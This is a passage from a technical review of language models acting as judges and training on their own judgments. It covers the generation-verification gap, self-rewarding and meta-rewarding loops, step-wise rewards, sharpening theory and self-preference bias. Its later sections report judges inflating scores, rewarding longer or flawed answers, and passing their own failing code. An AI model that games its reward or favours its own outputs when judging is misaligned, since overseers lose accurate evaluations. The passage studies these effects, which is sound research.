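where û_g is the judge's estimate. If w is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, f_w simply produces the answers that the judge keeps. If w is the exponential of the estimate divided by β, f_w is the ideal policy under the KL-penalised objective. The generation-verification gap is the improvement:

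gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f).

When f and g are the same model, a positive gap means the model can select answers that are better than its average answer. For a single prompt, the gap is Cov(w, u) / E[w], the covariance of weight and quality divided by the average weight. A judge can therefore be useful without being very accurate, as long as better answers tend to get more weight.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Right answers that the judge accepts make up 54% of the total and wrong ones 12%, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 22 points over the model's own accuracy. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same judge would raise this to 96%, a gap of only 6 points. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the largest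 improvement possible. In this example, the relative gap rises from 0.55 to 0.64 while the absolute gap shrinks.

The team measured both gaps on two mathematics benchmarks with models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and evaluated each answer once. Llama 2 7B and the smallest models, such as Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters, had a gap of zero or less with nearly every way of judging. These models solved some of the problems, but filtering answers by their own evaluations did not help, so they could not improve themselves this way.

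With larger models, the result depended on how they judged. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. Judging by the probability of the word "Correct", without reasoning, failed even for some models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. When one model wrote and another judged, the gap grew with the judge's ability and shrank as the writer's ability increased.

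Song and colleagues used base models to avoid the effects of later training. The results for a few instruction-following versions were noisier. Because mathematics has right answers, the experiment also provides little evidence about how well a model can judge something like a condolence letter.

### Facts that a model recognises but cannot recall

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) looked for a gap between models' ability to verify facts and their ability to produce them. They taught eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 150 invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. Every model learned to recognise a correct statement before it could produce the answer. When they then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to answer questions about the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify those facts declined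 more slowly.

Then the researchers changed the facts so that the disease had a different cure. The models gave the new answer when asked, but as judges they accepted both the new and old answers. Such a judge would mark an old answer as correct, and the policy is likely to produce outdated answers because it may have learned from the same texts.

Frontier models such as GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern with share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. They could both state and verify well-covered facts, but could do neither when a fact was too obscure. They were better at verifying facts than stating them only for facts in between, so a judge's advantage in factual knowledge may be confined to half-learned facts.

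This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that most models could not improve themselves at retrieving information. The results may differ because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested whether a model could reject a wrong answer that somebody else had proposed. In self-improvement, the wrong answers are the model's own, and it wrote them because it found them likely.

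### Whether a judge can be simpler than the policy

Developers who train a reward model and then a policy usually get better results than those who train the policy directly on the same comparisons with DPO, even though the reward model cannot add information to the data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, uses the gap to explain why. It proves that the two methods produce the same policy if reward models and policies can represent exactly the same set of reward functions and training finds the optimum.

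On the Reddit summarisation task, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy won 49.7% of comparisons after ordinary DPO and 52.2% after twice as much DPO training. It won 56.1% with online DPO, in which a reward model trained on the same data ranked the policy's new summaries.

The proposed explanation is that the rule for recognising a good summary is simpler than the rule for writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, so a reward model needs fewer comparisons than a policy trained on them directly. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

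This predicts that the advantage will vanish when checking is as hard as answering, and the paper tests this in two ways. The first shortens the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging. Ordinary DPO then won 21.9% of comparisons and online DPO 23.2%, a much smaller gain than before. The second defines quality by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human summary hidden from both the policy and the reward model. A perfect judge would need access to those summaries, and a model with that access could copy them out. On this measure, online DPO scored 0.352 and ordinary DPO 0.354.

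Both results fit the explanation, but the ROUGE-L test also has a simpler one. A reward model without access to the reference summary may just be inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model doesn't help, whether or not writing a summary is as hard as judging one.

The paper's other evidence is that reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters did almost equally well at choosing among up to 25 summaries. Choosing the best of 25 moves the output distribution by a KL distance of only about 2.3. A small reward model may be adequate for such light selection and still fail under the much stronger optimisation of a long training run. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that larger reward models allow higher gains.

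### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

A pairwise judge that guesses will be right half the time. If a judge picks the better answer for the right reasons in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest, it will be right in 80% of cases, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will come from guessing.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar proportions in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* when they compared judges' critiques with those of human annotators. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a judge with 7 billion parameters. In one example, a judge said that two answers about the French Revolution were both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. A human annotator also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. Such mismatches were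 rare in mathematics because invalid reasoning seldom leads to the right number.

"Flawed" here means that another model judged the critique not to match the annotator's main points. Some of these critiques may have given sound reasons that the annotator never mentioned. On 49 critiques that the researchers labelled, Gemini's matching was right up to 94% of the time, depending on how they measured similarity. Checking a judge's reasons is evidently harder than checking its verdicts. When Gemini had to evaluate the critiques without seeing the human ones, it was right only 73% of the time, and the small model GPT-5 mini only 49%.

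A wrong reason matters more in training than in a single comparison. The judge in the example would reward a well-structured answer full of errors just as readily. Training the judge only on whether its verdicts are correct makes this worse, because GRPO then reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as a sound judgment. Wang and colleagues added a bonus for agreement with the human critique, which improved both the accuracy and the critiques of two judges. Chen and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for finding the right differences, so a lucky guess receives little reward. Both methods need evidence about which reasons are good, which ultimately comes from human labels.

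### Judging a stronger model

A judge that cannot solve a problem has trouble recognising a correct solution. Son and colleagues report that even the best judges of 2024 struggled with questions that required complex reasoning. Judges can now handle harder questions, but the policies they judge have also improved.

Dorner and colleagues show how badly this can distort a comparison of models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and counts a model's answer as correct if it matches the judge's. Model A answers the same 80 correctly and 5 more, while model B answers the 80 and 15 more. Model A matches the judge on the 80 questions both get right and the 15 both get wrong, so it scores 95. Model B matches it on 80 and 5, so it scores 85. The judge ranks the better model lower, although most of its verdicts are right. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Llama 3 70B was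 79% accurate, but ranking ten leading models by how often they agreed with its answers changed their order considerably.

A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge ranks models correctly. A judge that agrees with the truth on 85% of answers may still overrate one model by 15 percentage points and underrate another by 15. In the worst case, its ranking is certain only for models more than 30 points apart.

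A developer can correct such errors with a small number of human labels, by measuring how far the judge is off on average and subtracting the difference. Dorner and colleagues prove how much the judge's verdicts can then contribute. Even an unlimited number of them is worth no more than multiplying the human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then save at most half of the human labels.

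The saving in human labels is often smaller. If a model is right 80% of the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, then ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, is about 0.26. In that case, 1,000 human labels combined with any number of verdicts are at most as informative as about 1,360 human labels alone.

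The theorem concerns measuring a model, but a judge that is nearly worthless for that can still be good enough to improve the model through training. If the same judge filters the same model's answers, the right answers it keeps make up 64% of all the answers, and the wrong ones it keeps make up 4%. Filtering therefore raises the share of right answers from 80% to 94%.

This works only if the judge's errors are random across the answers to each question. If the judge instead relies on a wrong solution for a fifth of the questions, it will reject the right answers to them and keep the answers that contain the same mistake. Training then makes the policy worse on those questions. The risk is greatest when the policy and the judge are the same model, since it may also favour its own answers.

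### More judgments instead of a larger judge

A judge that writes out its reasoning can reach a different score on each run, whereas a scalar reward model always gives the same answer the same score. Developers can therefore spend more computation on a verdict by running the judge several times, without enlarging the model.

Liu and colleagues built DeepSeek-GRM around this idea. They started from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and first fine-tuned it on judgments that matched existing preference labels. They then trained it with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 when the answer with the best label got the highest score and −1 otherwise. The judge writes new principles on each run, so adding up the scores combines several points of view. A small scalar model can also discard runs whose critiques look unreliable. The team report that sampling up to 32 judgments improved the results more than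 using larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters.

The choice of principles seems to matter, though the evidence is less direct. On difficult chat questions, the original Gemma model was 59.1% accurate without principles, 64.0% with its own principles, and 68.0% with principles that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict. The team used the correct answers to select that last set, so 68.0% is what better principles could achieve rather than the accuracy to expect in practice. GPT-4o was no more accurate with its own principles than without them.

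As with ensembles, repeating the judgment does not remove a bias that all the runs share. Suppose answer A deserves one point more than B, and the difference between the judge's scores varies from run to run, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. One run picks A 69% of the time, and the total of eight runs picks it 92% of the time. Now suppose the judge also overrates B by 1.5 points because B is longer. One run then picks A 40% of the time, eight runs 24% and 32 runs 8%, so adding runs makes the biased judge more consistently wrong.

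Sampling more answers for the judge to choose from can also make the result worse. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse a simplified version in which each answer is a number and its error is the squared distance from the true value. The judge prefers answers close to its own target, which may differ from the true value. If the two are close enough, more samples always reduce the error, and with a perfect judge that always picks the best answer, the error falls as 1/k² for k answers. If they are too far apart, the error rises once the number of answers passes an optimum.

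For example, suppose the true value is 10 and a model's answers vary around 9 with a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores answers higher the closer they are to 11, and picks the highest-scoring one. A single answer has an average squared error of 2. With five answers, the judge's pick is usually near 10, and the error falls to about 0.5. With thousands of answers, there is always one very close to 11, so the error rises to 1. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in quality.

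The best setting also depends on how strictly the selection follows the judge. In the model, choosing an answer at random, with a preference for high scores, can beat always taking the top-scoring answer because it limits the damage from a wrong target. Halder and Pehlevan found both a best number of answers and a best degree of randomness when small language models solved school mathematics problems and a 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers. Their analysis predicts that extra sampling helps less, relative to more training, on harder tasks.

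Running the judge also adds to the cost. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a file conversion, 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the conversion itself.

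## How a model is trained on its own judgments

In self-rewarding training, a model learns from its own judgments of its answers. The name comes from an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B this way.

### One round of self-rewarding

The loop starts with 3,200 human-written instructions and top-ranked answers, which Yuan and colleagues took from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which volunteers wrote and ranked answers. They also needed examples of judging, which the dataset does not contain. To make them, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 on the 3,200 examples and had it write a justification and a score out of 5 for other Open Assistant answers. They kept judgments only if the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. They also discarded some of the judgments with a score of 4, which the model gave too often, leaving 1,630 judging examples.

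Fine-tuning the pretrained model on both sets produced the first self-rewarding model, M1. A round of self-training then has five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of eight examples.
2. The current self-rewarding model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer three times, and a program averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the chosen and rejected answers of a DPO pair. If their scores are equal, the team drops the prompt.
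5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the resulting model is both policy and judge in the next round.

If four answers have average scores of 4.33, 4.00, 3.67 and 3.33, training uses only the first and last as a pair, and makes the first more likely relative to the last. M1 produced 3,964 such pairs for training M2, and M2 produced 6,942 for training M3.

The rejected answers were necessary. When the team instead fine-tuned the model on 11,254 of its own answers that had received a perfect score, it won 29% of comparisons with the supervised baseline and lost 30%.

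Claude 2, a judge from another company, also helped to prevent overtraining. Every 200 training steps, it compared the latest answers from the model being trained with that model's earlier ones, and the team used these comparisons to decide when to stop.

### Higher win rates and longer answers

On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 preferred M1's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's in 9.94% of cases, M2's in 15.38% and M3's in 20.44%. M3 beat M2 in 47.7% of direct comparisons and lost in 12.5%, with the rest tied. GPT-4 judged nearly all of these tests. Members of the team also compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written them, and they too preferred the later models.

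The answers also got longer, averaging 1,092 characters for M1, 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. These win rates are not corrected for length, and both GPT-4 and human readers may favour longer answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the improvement, but they did not measure how much.

The AlpacaEval win rate did not rise for mathematics and logical reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics test, fell from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 35.5% to 31.9%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They called the results preliminary and expected the improvement to level off in practice.

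### Where the judging skill came from

The more unusual claim is that the judge improved too. The team tested this on held-out Open Assistant answers that people had ranked.

| Model | Training data | Pairwise agreement with people | Rank correlation (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | Instructions | 65.1% | 0.253 |
| M1 | Instructions and judging examples | 78.7% | 0.279 |
| M2 | The same, plus one round of self-training | 80.4% | 0.331 |
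| M3 | The same, plus two rounds of self-training | 81.7% | 0.349 |

The human-filtered judging examples raised pairwise agreement by 13.6 points, and self-training raised it by 3.0. Rank correlation rose more from self-training (0.070) than from the judging examples (0.026). The two measures may treat tied scores differently, so each step's contribution is less clear than the agreement figures suggest. The test also covered only 541 answers to about 190 prompts. These make somewhat more than 500 pairs, so a gain of 3 points amounts to perhaps 15 or 20 pairs.

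Any improvement in judging from self-training must be a side effect, because the DPO pairs contain answers to ordinary prompts and no verdicts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows judging instructions better.

When the team ran the loop without the judging examples, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and most of the scores it did give were 4. The two rounds then produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs. The models still improved on the supervised baseline, but by much less.

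The wording of the judging prompt mattered even more. When the prompt asked the supervised baseline to choose one of five described grades of quality instead of adding up points, the model's agreement with people fell from 65.1% to 26.6% of pairs, and its scores had a correlation of −0.18 with the human ranking.

These experiments cannot show whether updating the judge helped the policy, because no run kept M1 as the judge for both rounds. M3 might have been just as good if it had been trained on M1's judgments, since the judge changed so little after its initial training.

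### Training the judge as well

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) suspected that self-rewarding levels off because it trains the model to answer but not to judge. They added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own verdicts on the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

The team started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned it on the judging data of Yuan and colleagues, and then trained it for four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. The model wrote seven answers to every prompt and judged each answer 11 times. For each prompt, the team took the answer whose scores varied most, and the meta-judge compared the verdicts on that answer two at a time, in both orders. The team converted the results into Elo ratings and made a DPO pair from the highest- and lowest-rated verdicts. The model trained on pairs of answers and pairs of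 verdicts in the first two rounds, and only on pairs of answers in the last two.

To stop the answers from getting longer, the team chose the shortest answer with a score near the top and rejected the longest one with a score near the bottom. If scores run from 3.6 to 4.6 and the tolerance is 0.4, the chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least 4.2, and the rejected answer is the longest one that scores at most 4.0. The average length then stayed close to 2,000 characters.

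After four rounds, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without the meta-judge reached 35.5%. Most of this difference appeared in the fourth round. After three rounds, the win rates were 35.5% with the meta-judge and 34.9% without it. The fourth round trained neither judge, and it used a length-control tolerance of 0.4 with the meta-judge but 0.1 without. Raising the tolerance to 0.3 in the version without the meta-judge increased its win rate only to 35.8%, so length control probably does not explain the whole gap. But the advantage may be partly luck. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult questions, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

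The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 62.8% at the start to 66.6% after two rounds, then fell to 63.0% after four. By then the policy had gained 16.5 points, although the judge had barely improved on this measure. Wu and colleagues suggest that the judge had adapted to the model's own answers and away from the human answers in this test. Another test gives some support for this. When each model picked the best and worst of seven answers by the original model, GPT-4 agreed with the choice 55.8% of the time before training and 64.5% after four rounds. However, the version without the meta-judge reached 64.4%, so training on verdicts had added almost nothing by the end.

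The meta-judge also became less useful. It preferred the verdict with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned to score more generously, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. It also began to award scores such as 4.75, although it was instructed to use whole points. Wu and colleagues say the obstacle to further progress in the third round was the meta-judge's bias towards whichever verdict came first. Nothing in the method trains or checks the meta-judge itself, so the original problem with the judge now applies to the meta-judge.

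Other results in the same work suggest that the quality of the evaluator matters more than whether it shares the policy's weights. SPPO, a similar loop that started from the same model but used an external reward model, reached 38.8% on AlpacaEval 2, almost as high as the version with the meta-judge. But when Wu and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B, a much larger external reward model, to pick answers in the first round, the win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% with the model's own judgments. They suspect that Starling favoured long answers.

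### Judging one step at a time

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues adapted the method to mathematics, where scoring whole solutions works badly. In their test with GPT-4o, agreement with human evaluation was 0.32 for scores of complete solutions and 0.88 for comparisons of two possible next steps.

Their model therefore builds a solution one step at a time. It writes six candidates for the next step and compares each one with all the others. The candidate with the most wins and the one with the fewest form a DPO pair, and the solution continues from the winner. If all six tie, the model goes back a step. The rejected text is then a single bad step instead of a whole solution that may be mostly sound.

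The team trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters for three rounds and compared the results with those of ordinary self-rewarding. The figures are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and method | Before self-training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole solutions | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7B, step by step | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole solutions | 57.1% | 55.8% |
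| 72B, step by step | 55.9% | 60.6% |

The averages give each benchmark equal weight, however, and two of the six are competitions with only 30 and 40 questions. The larger model answered three more questions correctly on one competition and five more on the other. These eight questions account for about four fifths of its average gain. Its accuracy on MATH, a much larger benchmark, rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%. The smaller model's rise on MATH, from 69.5% to 73.3%, is better evidence that the method works.

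The models learned to judge almost entirely from OpenAI's o1 and human labels. To create judging examples, Zhang and colleagues first trained a reward model on PRM800K, a set of human labels for individual steps. They then had o1 write verdicts and kept those that agreed with the reward model and did not change when the order of the steps was reversed. Training on about 4,200 of these examples raised judging accuracy from 57.2% to 92.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 73.4% to 95.6% for the 72-billion-parameter model. Three rounds of self-training then improved the policies but not their judging accuracy, which ended at 92.2% and 95.6%.

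### Fading differences and longer runs

As the answers improve, the pairs can become less informative. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) explains this with the gradient of the DPO loss, whose direction is

∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x).

If the chosen and rejected answers are nearly the same, their terms in the gradient nearly cancel and the policy learns little from the pair. The proposed remedy takes the rejected answer from an earlier model and the chosen one from a temporary, further-trained version of the current model. This keeps the two answers different and the gradient stronger, but the policy may not learn anything more useful, because the earlier model's mistakes may be ones that the current model no longer makes.

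A judge can also improve for several rounds when judging is the only skill being trained. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes an 11-billion-parameter judge for answers about images. Over four rounds, the share of its generated training data that passed the filter rose from 19% to 43%. The final judge performed comparably to Claude 3.5 and a 90-billion-parameter Llama model on VL-RewardBench, a test with known correct choices. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, reviewers preferred the judge's later reasoning in 55% of cases and its early reasoning in 10%. This is the clearest case of a judge improving without human labels, though the gains were largest in the early rounds.

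Other researchers have dropped separate rounds. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a Google Gemma 4 model with about 4.5 billion effective parameters, using a judge that shared the policy's weights and changed at every training step. The model wrote eight arguments about a moral dilemma from a classic novel, then judged which argument was better in each of the 28 possible pairs, once in each order. If the two orders produced different winners, the pair counted as a tie.

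After 48 steps, the policy had become more consistent. On ambiguous dilemmas outside the training set, reversing the order of the options changed its choice in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also accepted a user's framing of a situation in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%.

The constant updates did not improve the judge. On pairs of human-written arguments that it decided both before and after training, its choices matched people's 82.4% of the time before and 82.2% after. But it left 47.3% of all pairs undecided after training, up from 33.5%, mostly because its choice depended on the order. The policy had become less sensitive to order when giving moral verdicts but more sensitive to it when judging.

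De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not train against a fixed judge, so self-judging may not be the cause. Their result still shows that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation for the success of repeated rounds. Their model does not write verdicts. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives it:

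r_t(x, y) = log π_t(y|x).

Putting this reward into the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β) / Z(x).

Each round raises the probabilities to a power greater than 1 and rescales them to add up to 1. (The objective and the loss in the paper use β in opposite ways, which agree only when β is 1. The formula here follows the loss.)

With β at 1, each round squares the probabilities. Suppose a question has three possible answers:

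| Answer | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This concentration of probability on answers a model already favours is called sharpening. If A is correct, accuracy rises from 50% to 87%. If B is correct, it falls from 30% to 11%, and further rounds bring it close to zero.

Fu and colleagues measure how much sharpening a model still needs by its policy condition number,

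κ = E[1 / π(y*(x)|x)],

where y*(x) is the model's own most likely answer to prompt x. If that answer has a probability of 0.5 for every prompt, κ is 2, and if it has 0.01, κ is 100. Long answers make κ enormous. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, which corresponds to a κ of about 38,000.

Their first theorem concerns a single update. It defines failure on a prompt as giving the model's own top answer a probability of at most one half. Below that level, choosing the likeliest token at each step can miss the top answer. For example, an answer that starts with "No" may have a probability of 0.4, while three answers that start with "Yes" have 0.2 each. The model starts with "Yes" and ends up with one of the less likely answers. For some hard problems, any method that makes one update from n samples must fail on a share of prompts of at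 least roughly

√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n).

Here κ₀ is the condition number of the starting model and |Π| is the number of models that training could produce. If κ₀ is 100, log|Π| is 10 and n is 100,000 samples, the share is about 10%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 4,000 samples, it is about 50%. The theorem shows that such hard problems exist, but not that ordinary prompts are among them.

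The main theorem covers T rounds. It bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of no more than 1 − δ. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up, and c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its top answer on any prompt. The last term depends on the starting model through κ₀ and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If n is 10,000 and c is 0.01, each extra round divides this term by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start.

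As stated, the theorem supports a much weaker conclusion. The definition of c includes the starting model, so 1/c is always at least κ₀, and 1/√c is always at least √κ₀. In the example, the first term in the brackets is 10 and the second is at most 10 after one round. More rounds can reduce the total from 20 to 10 at most, and the starting model's lowest confidence still limits the bound through c. Leaving the starting model out of c would make the fading of the second term meaningful, but the theorem would then assume that the later models are confident, which is much of what it is meant to show.

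Fu and colleagues also say their result matches the experiments, in which large early gains level off. Yuan and colleagues' AlpacaEval results do not show this pattern, since the win rate rose by 5.4 points in one round and 5.1 in the next.

### Sharpening and correctness

Even a tighter bound would prove only that the final model is confident in its own favourite answer, because the theorem does not refer to the right answer. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds do not target any external preference. The theorem also requires β to be no larger than about 1/√n. With 10,000 samples, β is at most 0.01 and the exponent is at least 101, so in the example a single round removes answer B almost completely.

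Sharpening can still raise average accuracy. Suppose the correct answer is A for 60% of questions and B for the other 40%, with the starting probabilities above. The model is right 42% of the time at first, 56% after two rounds and eventually 60%, when it no longer answers any of the B questions correctly. If A is correct for only 30% of questions, accuracy falls from 36% to 34% after two rounds and approaches 30%. The outcome depends on how often the model's favourite answer is already right, which can't be determined from the model's own probabilities. Training can also collapse when the reward is agreement with the majority of a model's own answers.

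A written verdict can contradict the policy's probabilities. With log-probability as the reward, the judge always ranks the answers as the policy does, so B can never overtake A. If the model instead reads the three answers and scores them 4, 5 and 3, the exact solution with β at 1 gives them probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. B becomes the most likely answer after one round, which is an improvement if the verdict is right and a new error if it is wrong. A positive generation-verification gap could let a model correct its most likely answer in this way, but the theorem does not cover this case.

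The two rewards also treat length differently. Fu and colleagues use an answer's log-probability, which falls with every additional token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 100 tokens gets a reward of −10.5 and one of 200 tokens gets −21.1. This reward would favour short answers if Fu and colleagues did not assume that all answers have the same length. By contrast, when Yuan and colleagues' model learned from its own written verdicts, its answers more than doubled in length.

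## How judges favour their own outputs and how the bias can grow

A model that trains on its own judgments can correct its writing habits only if it does not favour those habits when judging. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants, makes this correction harder. Researchers usually measure self-preference by having a model compare its own answers with another model's. In self-rewarding training, all the answers come from the same model, so these measurements do not directly apply.

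### Separating bias from merit

A judge that picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons may be biased, or its answers may be better. Early measurements did not always separate the two explanations. The best-known is a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. According to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), the study found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own texts to some extent, and that models with better recognition favoured their own texts more.

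Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, object that such measurements also rise when a judge's answers really are better. They therefore had three uninvolved models vote on each pair of answers and treated the result as the gold judgment. Their bias score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judges give them. For example, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama gave the same answers 50.0%. The gold judges gave them 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers even though it rated them higher than Llama did.

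On open-ended questions, the score fell sharply with size, from 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend larger models as judges. But the trend may show mainly that very small models cannot judge. A judge that picks at random gives itself half the wins, however bad its answers are. If the gold judges preferred the smallest model's answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B only 8.3% of the time, which is plausible, random picking alone would produce a score of 41.7 (50 minus 8.3).

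Another way to remove the effect of quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 other models to 100 questions. They counted two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a 10-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, seeing each pair in both orders. The bias is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs that other models wrote.

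LongCat-Flash, a chat model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. Of the 13 models that could reliably tell good answers from much worse ones, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points and four disfavoured them by more than 8 points, so being able to judge quality does not prevent bias in either direction.

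As Yang and colleagues define it, the baseline cannot remove general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, although they claim it does. Each answer in a pair from other models serves once as the target and once as the rival, so the baseline is half the share of pairs that the judge decides the same way in both orders. If LongCat favours long answers and also writes them, it will score above its baseline without any special preference for its own text. The score therefore measures how far a judge favours answers like its own, for whatever reason. That is arguably the more useful quantity for training, because the policy gets the reward either way.

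### Criteria that a program can check

Gold judges and quality scores come from models with biases of their own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem with tasks that a program can check. Twelve models wrote solutions to 177 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Each model then judged, test by test, whether its own and the other models' programs met the requirement. The main measure looks only at tests that a program really failed:

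ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

"Unrelated" excludes models from the judge's own family. A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient with everybody.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
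| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

Eight of the twelve judges had a ratio reliably above 1. GPT-5 had a very large ratio but also the highest overall accuracy, 97%, because its programs failed only 337 tests. As judge, it wrongly passed 128 of those, which raised its apparent pass rate by little more than 2 percentage points. These errors matter more in training, because the policy needs to learn from its failures and the judge would reward more than a third of them.

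The mistakes of a model that programs well may be harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups they highlight and 0 in the easiest. The grouping made more difference for GPT-OSS-120B, whose ratios in the two hardest of these groups were 1.1 and 2.0, neither clearly different from 1. A stricter comparison used only the 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. As a judge, GPT-5 still passed its own failures about 5.5 times as often as Claude's.

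Even this does not prove favouritism. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the program, it may well misread it the same way when it judges. Claude's program could fail the same test because of a different mistake. The two explanations call for different remedies, because hiding the author's identity does not correct a repeated misreading.

The bias was weaker on other tasks. On IFEval, which tests instructions such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were reliably above it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, the reference was a majority vote of five judges. GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain, while both Llama judges were stricter with their own answers than with those of unrelated models.

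A judge's bias towards its own outputs can depend heavily on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was lenient with its own code, roughly neutral on IFEval and HealthBench, and harsh on its own answers in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. A developer who tests a judge for self-preference on one kind of task therefore learns little about its bias on others.

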